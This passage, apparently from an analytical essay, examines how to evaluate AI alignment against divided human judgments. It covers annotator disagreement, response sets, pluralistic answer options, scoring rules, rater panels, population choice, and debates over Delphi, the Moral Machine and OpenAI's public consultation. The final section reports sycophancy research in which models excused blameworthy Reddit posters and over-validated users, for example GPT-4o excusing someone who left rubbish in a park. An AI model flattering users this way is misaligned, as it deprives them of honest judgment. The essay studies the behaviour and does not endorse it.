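| Each worker separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 |

Modelling workers separately widened the gap. Accuracy fell most on divided posts with the majority label "offensive", from 45% to 25%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't repair these labels, and that researchers should collect them differently, for instance by asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5.

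A graded scale may well be a good idea, but the experiment is weak evidence that separate modelling fails. A classifier that had learned a minority's standard would be marked wrong on exactly the posts where the minority dissents. The researchers also averaged the predictions for 106 workers into one answer, which, as they acknowledge, collapses the disagreement again. The separate model had one clear advantage, which was that it was less confident in its mistakes. When it was wrong about a post on the hateful–offensive boundary, its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. A website could use that lower confidence to decide which posts a person should check.

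Some of the workers had also labelled as few as 50 training posts, which isn't much to learn a person's standard from. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) get around this by grouping annotators who tend to agree and treating each group as one annotator. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, 11 annotators formed three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this generally worked better than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately. Pooling gives the classifier more examples of each point of view, although a group of four or five people can still outvote a dissenter within it. Belay and colleagues also scored their classifiers against majority labels, so their result shows that grouping helps to predict the majority, but not how well the classifiers captured anyone else's view.

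### Other answers people would accept

A parent who chooses "never" might still find "only if there are signs of danger" acceptable. A person's response set is all the answers they consider acceptable, and a question that allows only one choice can't record it.

Chua and colleagues collected response sets from 20 Malaysians for 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects such as religion and language. A language model had generated the prompts from topics common in Malaysian online discussions, and each prompt had three AI-generated replies. Three participants per prompt marked each reply as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. In 225 of the 321 response sets (70%), the participant accepted more than one reply. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies each had majority support, from two or all three participants. On a prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all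 three participants accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business communication.

The researchers then compared each reply's total support with the number of prompts it would win if only one reply per prompt could count:

| Reply | Prompts won | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 193 |

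Picking winners puts A well ahead of B, although B had slightly more support in total. It also makes C look unpopular, though C had almost as many acceptances as the others. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the number of wins depends a good deal on how the researchers broke ties. "A" and "B" are also only positions in a list, and the replies in those positions were different for each prompt, so the result doesn't mean that any particular opinion was more popular than it looked.

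The 79% figure needs even more care, because a majority of three people is easy to reach. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, two or more replies would have had majority support on about 80% of prompts. So the figure reflects how readily people accepted replies in general, and isn't evidence that they agreed on which ones were good.

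The finding that people accepted several replies in 70% of judgments is more useful, since it doesn't depend on combining votes. But it comes from 20 people, who may have understood "acceptable" differently, and from prompts on subjects where people's backgrounds were likely to affect their answers. Chua and colleagues present the study as showing that this loss can happen, not as an estimate for Malaysia. Showing which replies have broad support would require many more people per prompt.

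### Answers nobody was offered

People can choose only among the answers they are shown. When developers collect preferences about chatbot replies, a language model usually writes the options. If all four replies to the message question recommend an honest talk with the teenager, the 20 people who said yes cannot express their view, and no aggregation rule can recover it. The same limitation affected OpenAI's test of CoVal, where the new replies to each prompt were closely related.

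Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much the options leave out. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four replies to each. The researchers selected three of the replies to differ in values. Some contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, and others contrasted economic and physical security with individual self-expression. The fourth was a model's ordinary reply.

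People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and placed people and models on the same two scales. In English, almost all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. This figure doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with the models' replies, since someone can prefer a more traditional answer and still find a secular one useful. The models' bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards tradition and security.

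Asking a model for several replies doesn't help much if it writes each one independently. On average, a set of four replies from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked for all four at once and told the model to represent diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention tradition or security.

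They also tested whether the narrow options would affect a model trained on people's choices. Using prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, they had an LLM judge pick the reply closest to a given value, such as tradition, and then trained models on these choices. When the options were ordinary replies, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value hardly more than before. When the options were deliberately varied, the trained models' replies beat the original models' replies on that value about 70–90% of the time. The judge applied the same preference throughout, so the difference came from the options.

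Zhang and colleagues used varied options to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can study what share of people preferred each one. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Half of them completed 26 or more conversations, so researchers can also see which preferences the same people tend to hold. But annotators had to choose a single favourite from four replies, so the dataset doesn't show which of the others they would have accepted.

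## Does the choice of reference change which model looks aligned?

Imagine three models answering the message question. One always says "never", and another always says "only if there are signs of danger". The third varies its answers so that it gives each one as often as the 100 people did. An evaluator could score them in at least four ways, numbering the answers 0, 1 and 2 to measure distance:

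| Model | Matches the plurality answer | Matches a randomly chosen person | Average distance from a randomly chosen person | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "never" | **100%** | **45%** | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Always "only if danger" | 0% | 35% | **0.65** | 0.65 |
| Same shares as the people | 45% | 36.5% | 0.815 | **0** |

Each model comes first on at least one score. The 36.5% is the chance that the third model and a random person give the same answer, calculated as 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20².

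Scoring against individuals instead of the plurality answer doesn't change the winner here, and never will, because including the less common answers can only lower the rate. But a score of 45% makes it clear that the model doesn't represent everyone. The second model also looks much better, going from complete failure to ten points behind the winner.

### Scoring against individuals

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, an early attempt to score this way, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers for tasks such as spotting toxic comments. They argued that because a website must either remove a comment or leave it up, a classifier could perfectly reproduce the share of annotators who chose each label and still make decisions that many users reject. They wanted to know what proportion of people would agree with each decision.

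Comparing the decisions with raw labels would count people's slips as opinions. So the method first estimates each person's "primary label", the one they would give most often if they rated the same item many times. It uses cases where the same person rated an item twice to estimate how often people slip.

The researchers used Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments rated for toxicity. In one group of divided comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Setting this equal to 2p(1 − p) gives p = 17.6%, the chance that a label isn't the person's primary one. The method then adjusts each label's share to (share − p)/(1 − 2p), so a 60–40 split becomes about 65–35. It draws a new set of labels from the adjusted shares and scores the classifier against each label.

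Gordon and colleagues applied this to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label, and so would score 100% against majority labels on any task. Against individuals, its accuracy was 99.7% for choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word, 91.1% for naming the object in a photograph, 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages, and 62.6% for judging whether articles were credible, though the credibility data covered just 50 articles.

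For toxic comments, the measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The imaginary classifier's score fell from 1 to 0.73, and a real classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The imaginary classifier also missed just over half of the individual "toxic" judgments, because those were about comments that most annotators considered fine.

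The limit of 0.73 applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no, although the paper describes it as the best that any classifier could achieve. A classifier that ranked comments by how many people would object could do better. The noise correction is also incomplete, so the corrected scores probably still treat some slips as real disagreement. The researchers checked the correction on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, which gave a better estimate of those annotators' primary labels. It brought accuracy only 27% closer to the value based on those better estimates.

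These results show that scoring a classifier against majority labels can greatly overstate how many people would agree with it, but they don't show a change in which toxicity classifier ranks higher.

### When a rater would accept either label

Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that people may accept a label other than their primary one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can change which model wins when evaluators choose an LLM judge. Evaluators usually choose the judge that most often matches a single "gold" label, built from several people's forced choices. They could instead collect each person's response set, which includes every label that person would accept.

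An invented comment shows how the two can disagree. Judge X and Judge Y each rate it many times, so they have percentages too:

| | Only "fine" is reasonable | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Picks "toxic" if forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Judge X | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge Y | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

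Judge X has the same response sets as the people, but when both labels are reasonable and only one can be chosen, the people pick "fine" and Judge X picks "toxic". Comparing forced choices therefore makes Judge Y look perfect and Judge X look wrong. But if a website removes any comment that at least half of its raters would accept as toxic, Judge X would make the same decision as the people, and Judge Y would not.

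Guerdan and colleagues break each forced choice down into two parts, which are the labels a person finds reasonable and how that person picks among them. The share of people who choose a label is

Σ (share with response set S) × (chance of choosing the label from S),

where the sum runs over all response sets. An extended version adds a third part, rater error. The researchers proved that an evaluator can't work back from the forced choices to the response sets unless the instructions settle what to do when several labels seem reasonable. A "maybe" option would do this, if raters had to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" were reasonable.

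The researchers tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, with nine commercial LLMs as judges. For each measure of agreement, they selected the judge that scored best, then checked how well it matched people's keep-or-remove decisions and how well it estimated how common a property such as toxicity was. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, the best judge of toxicity by response sets ranked seventh by forced choices.

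The 31% is a worst case that depends on an assumption about people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to guess how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried the range of rates they had measured in LLMs, which ran from about 10% to 53% for ratings of how fluent a text was. Nobody knows whether people fall in the same range on these tasks, but the Malaysian participants accepted more than one chatbot reply in 70% of cases, which suggests that flexible raters aren't rare.

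When the assumed rate of flexibility was below roughly 20–30%, the simpler method of choosing a judge by how closely its forced-choice shares matched people's was nearly as good as using response sets. Matching single labels was worse, even at low rates. Evaluators who already have forced-choice data don't need to start again, since collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

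### Comparing a judge with an average

A mean rating can mislead in a different way. It flatters LLM judges, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Their clearest evidence comes from 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by the same five LLMs and by three people. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

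| Criterion | Two people | Two LLMs | One LLM and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

Task quality means meeting requirements that a rater can check. On this criterion, an LLM agrees with a person slightly less than another person does. But if the evaluator compares the LLMs with the average of all three people instead, the LLMs' correlation rises from 0.418 to 0.519. The LLMs then appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other, although none of the ratings have changed.

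Basic statistics predicts the size of this increase. If a judge has a correlation of r with each of *k* raters, who have a correlation of ρ with each other and use the scale equally widely, its correlation with their average is

r × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)).

With three raters, that is 0.418 × √(3/1.948), or about 0.52. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared both the LLMs and a held-out person with the average of the other two people, the person again had the higher correlation, about 0.55 against 0.49 for the LLMs.

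The average is the right target for an evaluator who wants to predict average opinion, and 0.519 is then the right figure. Averaging has little effect on which judge ranks first, because it multiplies every judge's correlation by about the same factor. But the average is misleading when the evaluator wants to know whether an LLM could replace a human rater.

The gap is larger on the other two criteria. The LLMs agree with each other about as much as people agree with each other, but they agree much less with people. A panel of LLMs would therefore give consistent ratings that differ from those of a human panel. Adding more LLMs doesn't close the gap, because their average moves towards the view they share. The paper groups hallucinations with the subjective criteria, which is debatable, since many invented facts can be checked.

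### More items or more raters?

Even with the right scoring rule, a small panel can put the wrong model first. Suppose the evaluator scores models by total variation distance but estimates the people's shares from only a few respondents, drawn at random from a large population with the 45/35/20 split. The average distances would be:

| Respondents | Always "never" | Same shares as the population |
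|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.55** | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.55 | **0.24** |
| 100 | 0.55 | **0.05** |

With one respondent, the observed shares are always 100% for one answer and 0% for the others. A model that varies its answers never matches them, so the model that always answers "never" scores better. Five respondents are enough to reverse the ranking on average, but a model with exactly the right shares still appears to be 0.24 away from them. A slightly worse model could easily score better by chance.

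On a fixed budget, getting more respondents per question means asking fewer questions. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off between the number of items, N, and the number of raters per item, K, in *Forest vs Tree*. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes their method. They built a simulator from five real datasets on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. The simulator generated ratings for two models, one of which they had made worse by a known amount. They could then see how reliably an evaluation with a given N and K would detect the difference.

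For accuracy against the majority label, it was better to have many items with a few raters each, because extra raters matter only if they change the most common answer. For total variation distance, it was better to have fewer items and many more raters per item. This score also needed the fewest ratings in total. About 1,000 ratings were often enough if the evaluator divided them well between items and raters, but even a much larger number could give unreliable results if divided badly.

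Two studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items, but their findings may not conflict. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, using seven datasets, that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The second study had only three ratings per item and compared one rating with two, so it can't show what would happen with 20 or 100. Ranking systems stably is also a different goal from measuring disagreement accurately.

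The same people usually rate many items, which makes the problem worse. If one of five raters is unusually strict, that strictness affects every item they see and doesn't average out. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included this effect in its simulations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. A benchmark with three to five raters per item may be adequate for finding the model that best predicts majority labels, but is poorly suited to finding the one that best reflects how people are divided.

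### Whose answers count?

A model can match a whole population perfectly and still be badly wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people choose option A, and in the second, 20% do. When asked to answer for each group, a model gets them the wrong way round:

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A | Total variation distance |
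|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The two errors cancel when the groups are combined. A model that got both groups right would also match the combined population perfectly. So would a model that ignored the groups and chose A half the time, even though it would be 0.3 away from each group. An evaluator who looks only at the combined shares can't tell these three models apart. Pooling can't make a model look worse, however, because the combined distance is never greater than the average of the groups' distances, weighted by group size.

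To see how much the reference population matters in real data, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial LLMs with 50,116 people. The people had taken part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model the survey's questions on values and opinions 20 times, in English, and kept its most common answer. They then scored each model against every person separately. For each question, the score was

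1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

and they averaged these scores over the questions and over the people in each group.

The models' overall scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. The differences between groups of people were smaller but far from negligible:

| Comparison | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Highest- and lowest-scoring models | 0.164 |
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
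| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Models were generally closer to people with more education, higher incomes and less religious belief, and to people in Scandinavia and central Europe. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain some of this, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

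The pattern was similar for most models, so changing the reference population usually raises or lowers all their scores together. It can still change the order of models with close scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.703 overall and one of the Mistral models scored 0.708, but Opus 4.6's score varied almost twice as much between countries, so either could plausibly score higher in a given country. Some models were closer to younger people and others to older people, so an evaluator interested in teenagers might choose a different model from one interested in pensioners.

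The scoring rule may have influenced the overall ranking more than the choice of population did. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and that same Mistral model, were also the ones that tended to choose the middle of the scale, which scoring by distance favours. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60, though each matches one person in five. The researchers concluded that people's own tendency to give extreme answers didn't explain the main differences between groups. But a model's high overall score could still reflect its tendency to choose middle answers as much as its values.

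Countries might also differ simply because some have more graduates or fewer religious people. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to give all of them a similar social make-up, but the differences between countries barely changed. They then tried to predict each person's score from their country and 15 social characteristics, such as education, occupation and religion. Together these explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model. Most of the variation was therefore between people who looked alike on all these measures, so a score for "Swedish graduates" would still average over people whom the model fits very differently.

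The importance of country also depended on the questions. Over the full set, country alone explained at least as much of the variation as all 15 social characteristics combined. On the 21 questions about personal values, in which people rate how much they resemble someone described in a sentence, country explained much less for most models. The researchers think the broader questions may partly capture a country's political climate and media. They also had to drop eight questions that at least one model never answered. Many of these were on controversial topics, so the scores leave out some subjects where the choice of population might have mattered most.

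## Does agreement make an answer the right target?

Counting can verify the measurement claim that 45 of these 100 people answered "never", but it can't establish the normative claim that a chatbot should tell parents never to read the messages. An evaluator who calls a model misaligned because it doesn't answer "never" needs to justify the step from what people say to what the model should say.

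One argument for using the crowd's answer as the target is that it is probably right. As the jury theorem shows, this requires people to be better than chance and not to share the same mistakes, which is hard to establish for a question about privacy and safety. Another argument is that people are entitled to decide how a widely used system behaves, whether or not they decide well. A town council can have the authority to close a street to cars even if closing it is a mistake. This argument can hold even when the majority is wrong, but it depends on how people reached the decision and what happens to those who are outvoted.

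### The case for following the public

A chatbot has to respond somehow to a worried parent, even if only by refusing. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public consultation, describes a model's default behaviour as powerful and argues that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. If a developer doesn't consult the public, its staff will choose the defaults based on their own views, or the defaults will result by accident from the training data. Gabriel and Ghazavi, in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), argue that AI systems should follow principles that the people affected widely endorse, because otherwise some people impose their views on others.

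That is a good argument for asking people, but a weaker one for adopting the most common answer, because a developer who has asked them could instead explain several views or let users choose.

Counting votes equally treats people as equals in one respect, but it doesn't determine which answer wins. Plurality and the Borda count both treat the 100 people equally, yet pick different answers, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method meets every condition we might want.

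A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to offer firmer support. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how alignment researchers use it. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI's, are consistent enough to represent with numbers called utilities. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

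U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, since someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider every position equally likely. But adding up utilities requires knowing how much each outcome matters to each person, on a scale that is comparable between people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a scale exists in general. Even if it does, a vote count doesn't contain this information, so the theorem doesn't support a plurality answer key.

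In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel starts instead from John Rawls's observation that reasonable people disagree about how to live and will go on disagreeing. They may still accept the same principles for a particular area of life, each for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights tend to promote welfare. Gabriel argues that we would need this kind of agreement even if someone discovered the true moral theory. The discoverer couldn't convince everybody by evidence and reason alone, so building the theory into powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who rejected it.

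An overlapping consensus requires much more than a plurality, so "never" falls far short. What people do agree on may also be too general to serve as an answer key. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but often don't help in choosing between goals. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. He also cites a review which found that 84 AI ethics documents converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them.

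### The dispute over Delphi

Researchers have already argued over these questions in the case of Delphi, a language model that judges short descriptions of everyday actions. A team mainly from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021, after training it on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. Delphi answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report that it was correct on 92.8% of new examples, counting an answer as correct if most of three crowd workers found it plausible.

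Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that this kind of averaging only makes sense for questions of fact. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the mean of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its real weight. Anyone can weigh an ox, but there is no similar check for a moral judgment, so Talat and colleagues call the comparison a category error. They point out that anti-Roma views are common in much of Europe and are the majority view in some areas. Many Americans once accepted slavery. People changed such norms by dissenting and arguing, and Talat and colleagues conclude that Delphi amounts to "populism without democracy" because it offers no way to do either.

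They also object that nobody is clearly responsible for Delphi's answers. The crowd workers never agreed to each new judgment and can't control how anyone uses it. If a company built Delphi into an automated system, a person who lost out from a decision would have little chance to contest it. This is a strong reason not to treat a survey as a democratic vote, where people can campaign, courts can protect rights, and voters can later reverse the result. But a developer's private choice usually lacks these protections too, so the objection supports adding them more than it supports ignoring the public.

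In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinion without endorsing it. They compare it to the World Values Survey, whose researchers have reported people's moral views since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. They say that treating Delphi's answers as binding would take a further argument, which they don't make. They also oppose using Delphi as a source of advice.

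The comparison would be more convincing if Delphi's answers were worded like survey results. Jiang and colleagues give "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive claim and "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescriptive one, but Delphi's answers leave out "people think". An evaluator can make the same mistake by reporting that a model is "correct" when it has only matched the crowd's answer.

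Jiang and colleagues have a better reply to another criticism, that conflicting judgments can't produce a coherent ethical system. Moral philosophers often start with conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together with general principles, a method called reflective equilibrium. But this method sometimes requires giving up a popular judgment because it conflicts with a principle that survives scrutiny. Crowd judgments can be a starting point for that process, but Delphi doesn't go on to revise them.

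The "category error" charge is also slightly overstated. If there are moral truths, many people's considered judgments could be some evidence about them. Jiang and colleagues mention this possibility, comparing it to averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, but don't commit to it. Slavery and anti-Roma prejudice are still damaging examples, because asking more people doesn't correct an error they share.

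In one of their own tests, Jiang and colleagues judged Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than the crowd's answers. They combined 38 rights from the Declaration with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers did not agree with 1.3% of the statements, with the most failures for disadvantaged groups such as poor and homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2% when the wording was "should have the right". They counted every failure as evidence of bias, which makes sense only if the Declaration takes priority over what Delphi learned from the crowd.

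### What equal votes do to a minority

The Moral Machine, a website run by researchers at MIT, asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could decide new cases. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as the age and number of victims, then averaged the weights across people.

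Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), discuss a related analysis of the same website's data and object that utilities inferred this way measure what people prefer, not what is ethical. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), ask instead whether averaging is a fair way to share power.

They imagine two groups, each with identical members, and represent a group's priorities as an arrow. If the arrows are φ degrees apart and the dilemmas vary equally in all directions, the groups agree on a fraction 1 − φ/180 of them. The averaged arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle between the average and the majority, divided by φ. For a minority of 30%, that gives:

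| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 83% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |

The minority therefore gets less than its share when the disagreement is greatest, even if everyone answers honestly. If people exaggerate to influence the average, the majority can always cancel out the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the exaggerated answers settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

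The result about exaggeration is probably less relevant to ordinary surveys, where respondents have little reason to answer strategically. But the table doesn't depend on that result, and a plurality answer key is harsher on a minority than averaging is. If the same 70 people outvote the same 30 on every question, the key never contains the answer the 30 chose. How much this matters depends on the questions. A group that always loses votes about the tone of a chatbot's jokes has less to complain about than one that always loses votes about whether insults against its members are acceptable.

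One remedy is to choose a person at random and follow that person's priorities. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody could gain by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues note the usual objection that this leaves too much to chance, especially for major decisions. They think that no voting rule will be enough and that people also need a way to discuss their differences.

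The Moral Machine's creators defend a more modest use of their results, telling policymakers what the public prefers, but even that proved difficult. Two psychologists, Bigman and Gray, asked people directly about general policies and included an option to treat everyone equally. About 80% chose that option when asked about children and elderly people, although people in the original dilemmas had favoured children. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reply, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, that the wording made equality more attractive because the other options used the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray used wording less favourable to equality, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

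Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 users who had set sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Users again preferred to save younger people. On social status, they had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas, but their most common slider setting was equal treatment. This change is more striking because the sliders had started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices. Awad and colleagues think users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their own choices. A reference can therefore record people's choices accurately and still be a target those people would reject.

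### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. People who compare chatbot replies are usually judging how helpful or harmless a reply is, not what they want overall, so their ratings are evidence about whether the reply meets a standard. On this view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as assistant or driver, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

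Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but this doesn't show that the chatbot should generate them, because copyright holders have a claim too. They suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. For harmful language, they suggest giving priority to the people it would affect most, who often know more about its effects.

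Their sketch of a good assistant also suggests a different way to judge replies to the message question. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about the user's values, helps with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and respects other people's interests, including the teenager's in this case. It might ask what the parent is afraid of, explain what secret reading could do to the child's trust, and suggest safer ways to find out more. This reply wouldn't match the answer "never", but it could be better advice than one that did.

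People also disagree about roles. Some think an assistant should defer to the parent, and others think it should stand up for the child. Someone has to combine these views, which brings back the problems with voting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't settle what would make the negotiation fair, but they reply that people can agree on a few general standards more easily than on every case, and that different systems can follow different standards.

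Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on a trial with 500 Americans, provides some evidence for this. A chatbot asked each person how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and tried to find the value behind the answer. Other participants then read short stories about someone who had moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. Of 71 comparisons with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two for disagreement about which value was wiser.

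That is impressive agreement on divisive subjects, but a language model wrote the stories, and a story about personal growth may make almost any change look wise. People can also agree that the girl should have a good mentor but disagree on what the mentor should tell her. Participants judged only the process, and the researchers expect satisfaction to fall once the results affect how a real model behaves.

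### How OpenAI used public input

OpenAI's consultation shows how a developer can seek the public's views without being bound by them. As in CoVal, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies to prompts, and they also explained their choices. The company then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies by applying OpenAI's Model Spec guidelines.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on principles such as honesty and fairness. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

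OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce these disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality.

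The reviewers had good reason not to adopt everything, since people's reactions to individual replies don't reveal some risks. Someone who ranks four replies to a political request can judge which is most useful, but not what would happen if a chatbot sent persuasive messages to millions of people. The rankings also don't show whether a model can reliably tell what a user intended, which OpenAI considered too.

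However, this leaves OpenAI with the final say, which public input was supposed to limit. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't confirm that the changes reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns, partly because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps. OpenAI published the data, which helps because outsiders can compare the rankings with its decisions. Letting participants vote on the proposed changes and contest rejections would help more.

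The 80% figure doesn't measure how good the Spec is. OpenAI could raise it by changing the Spec to match the crowd's views on political persuasion, but that might make the Spec worse. The figure may also be too high, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could have affected how the model interpreted the Spec. We also can't tell from a disagreement whether the Spec or the crowd should change. Resnik and Hosseini propose "debatable alignment" as a category separate from misalignment (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment*, 2026), which seems to describe many of these cases fairly.

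### Reddit verdicts and flattery

Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, face the same problem on a smaller scale. They can't say a model is too kind to someone without some idea of how kind it should be. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT study, took its standard from r/AmITheAsshole. It tested eight models on 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment did not.

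On average, the models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the top comment had assigned blame, with rates ranging from 18% to 65%. In one case, the poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park with no bins. The human reply blamed the poster and explained that the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the poster wasn't at fault and praised the intention to clean up.

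This is good evidence that the models were often more lenient than the forum, but it doesn't show that they were wrong 42% of the time. The forum's readers hear only one side of each story, and a top comment doesn't show how closely they were divided. If 55% of readers blamed the poster, a model that didn't would agree with the other 45%. The posts where the forum cleared the poster are also an essential check, because a model that blamed everyone would never miss a case of wrongdoing.

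Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with people on 3,027 open-ended advice questions:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

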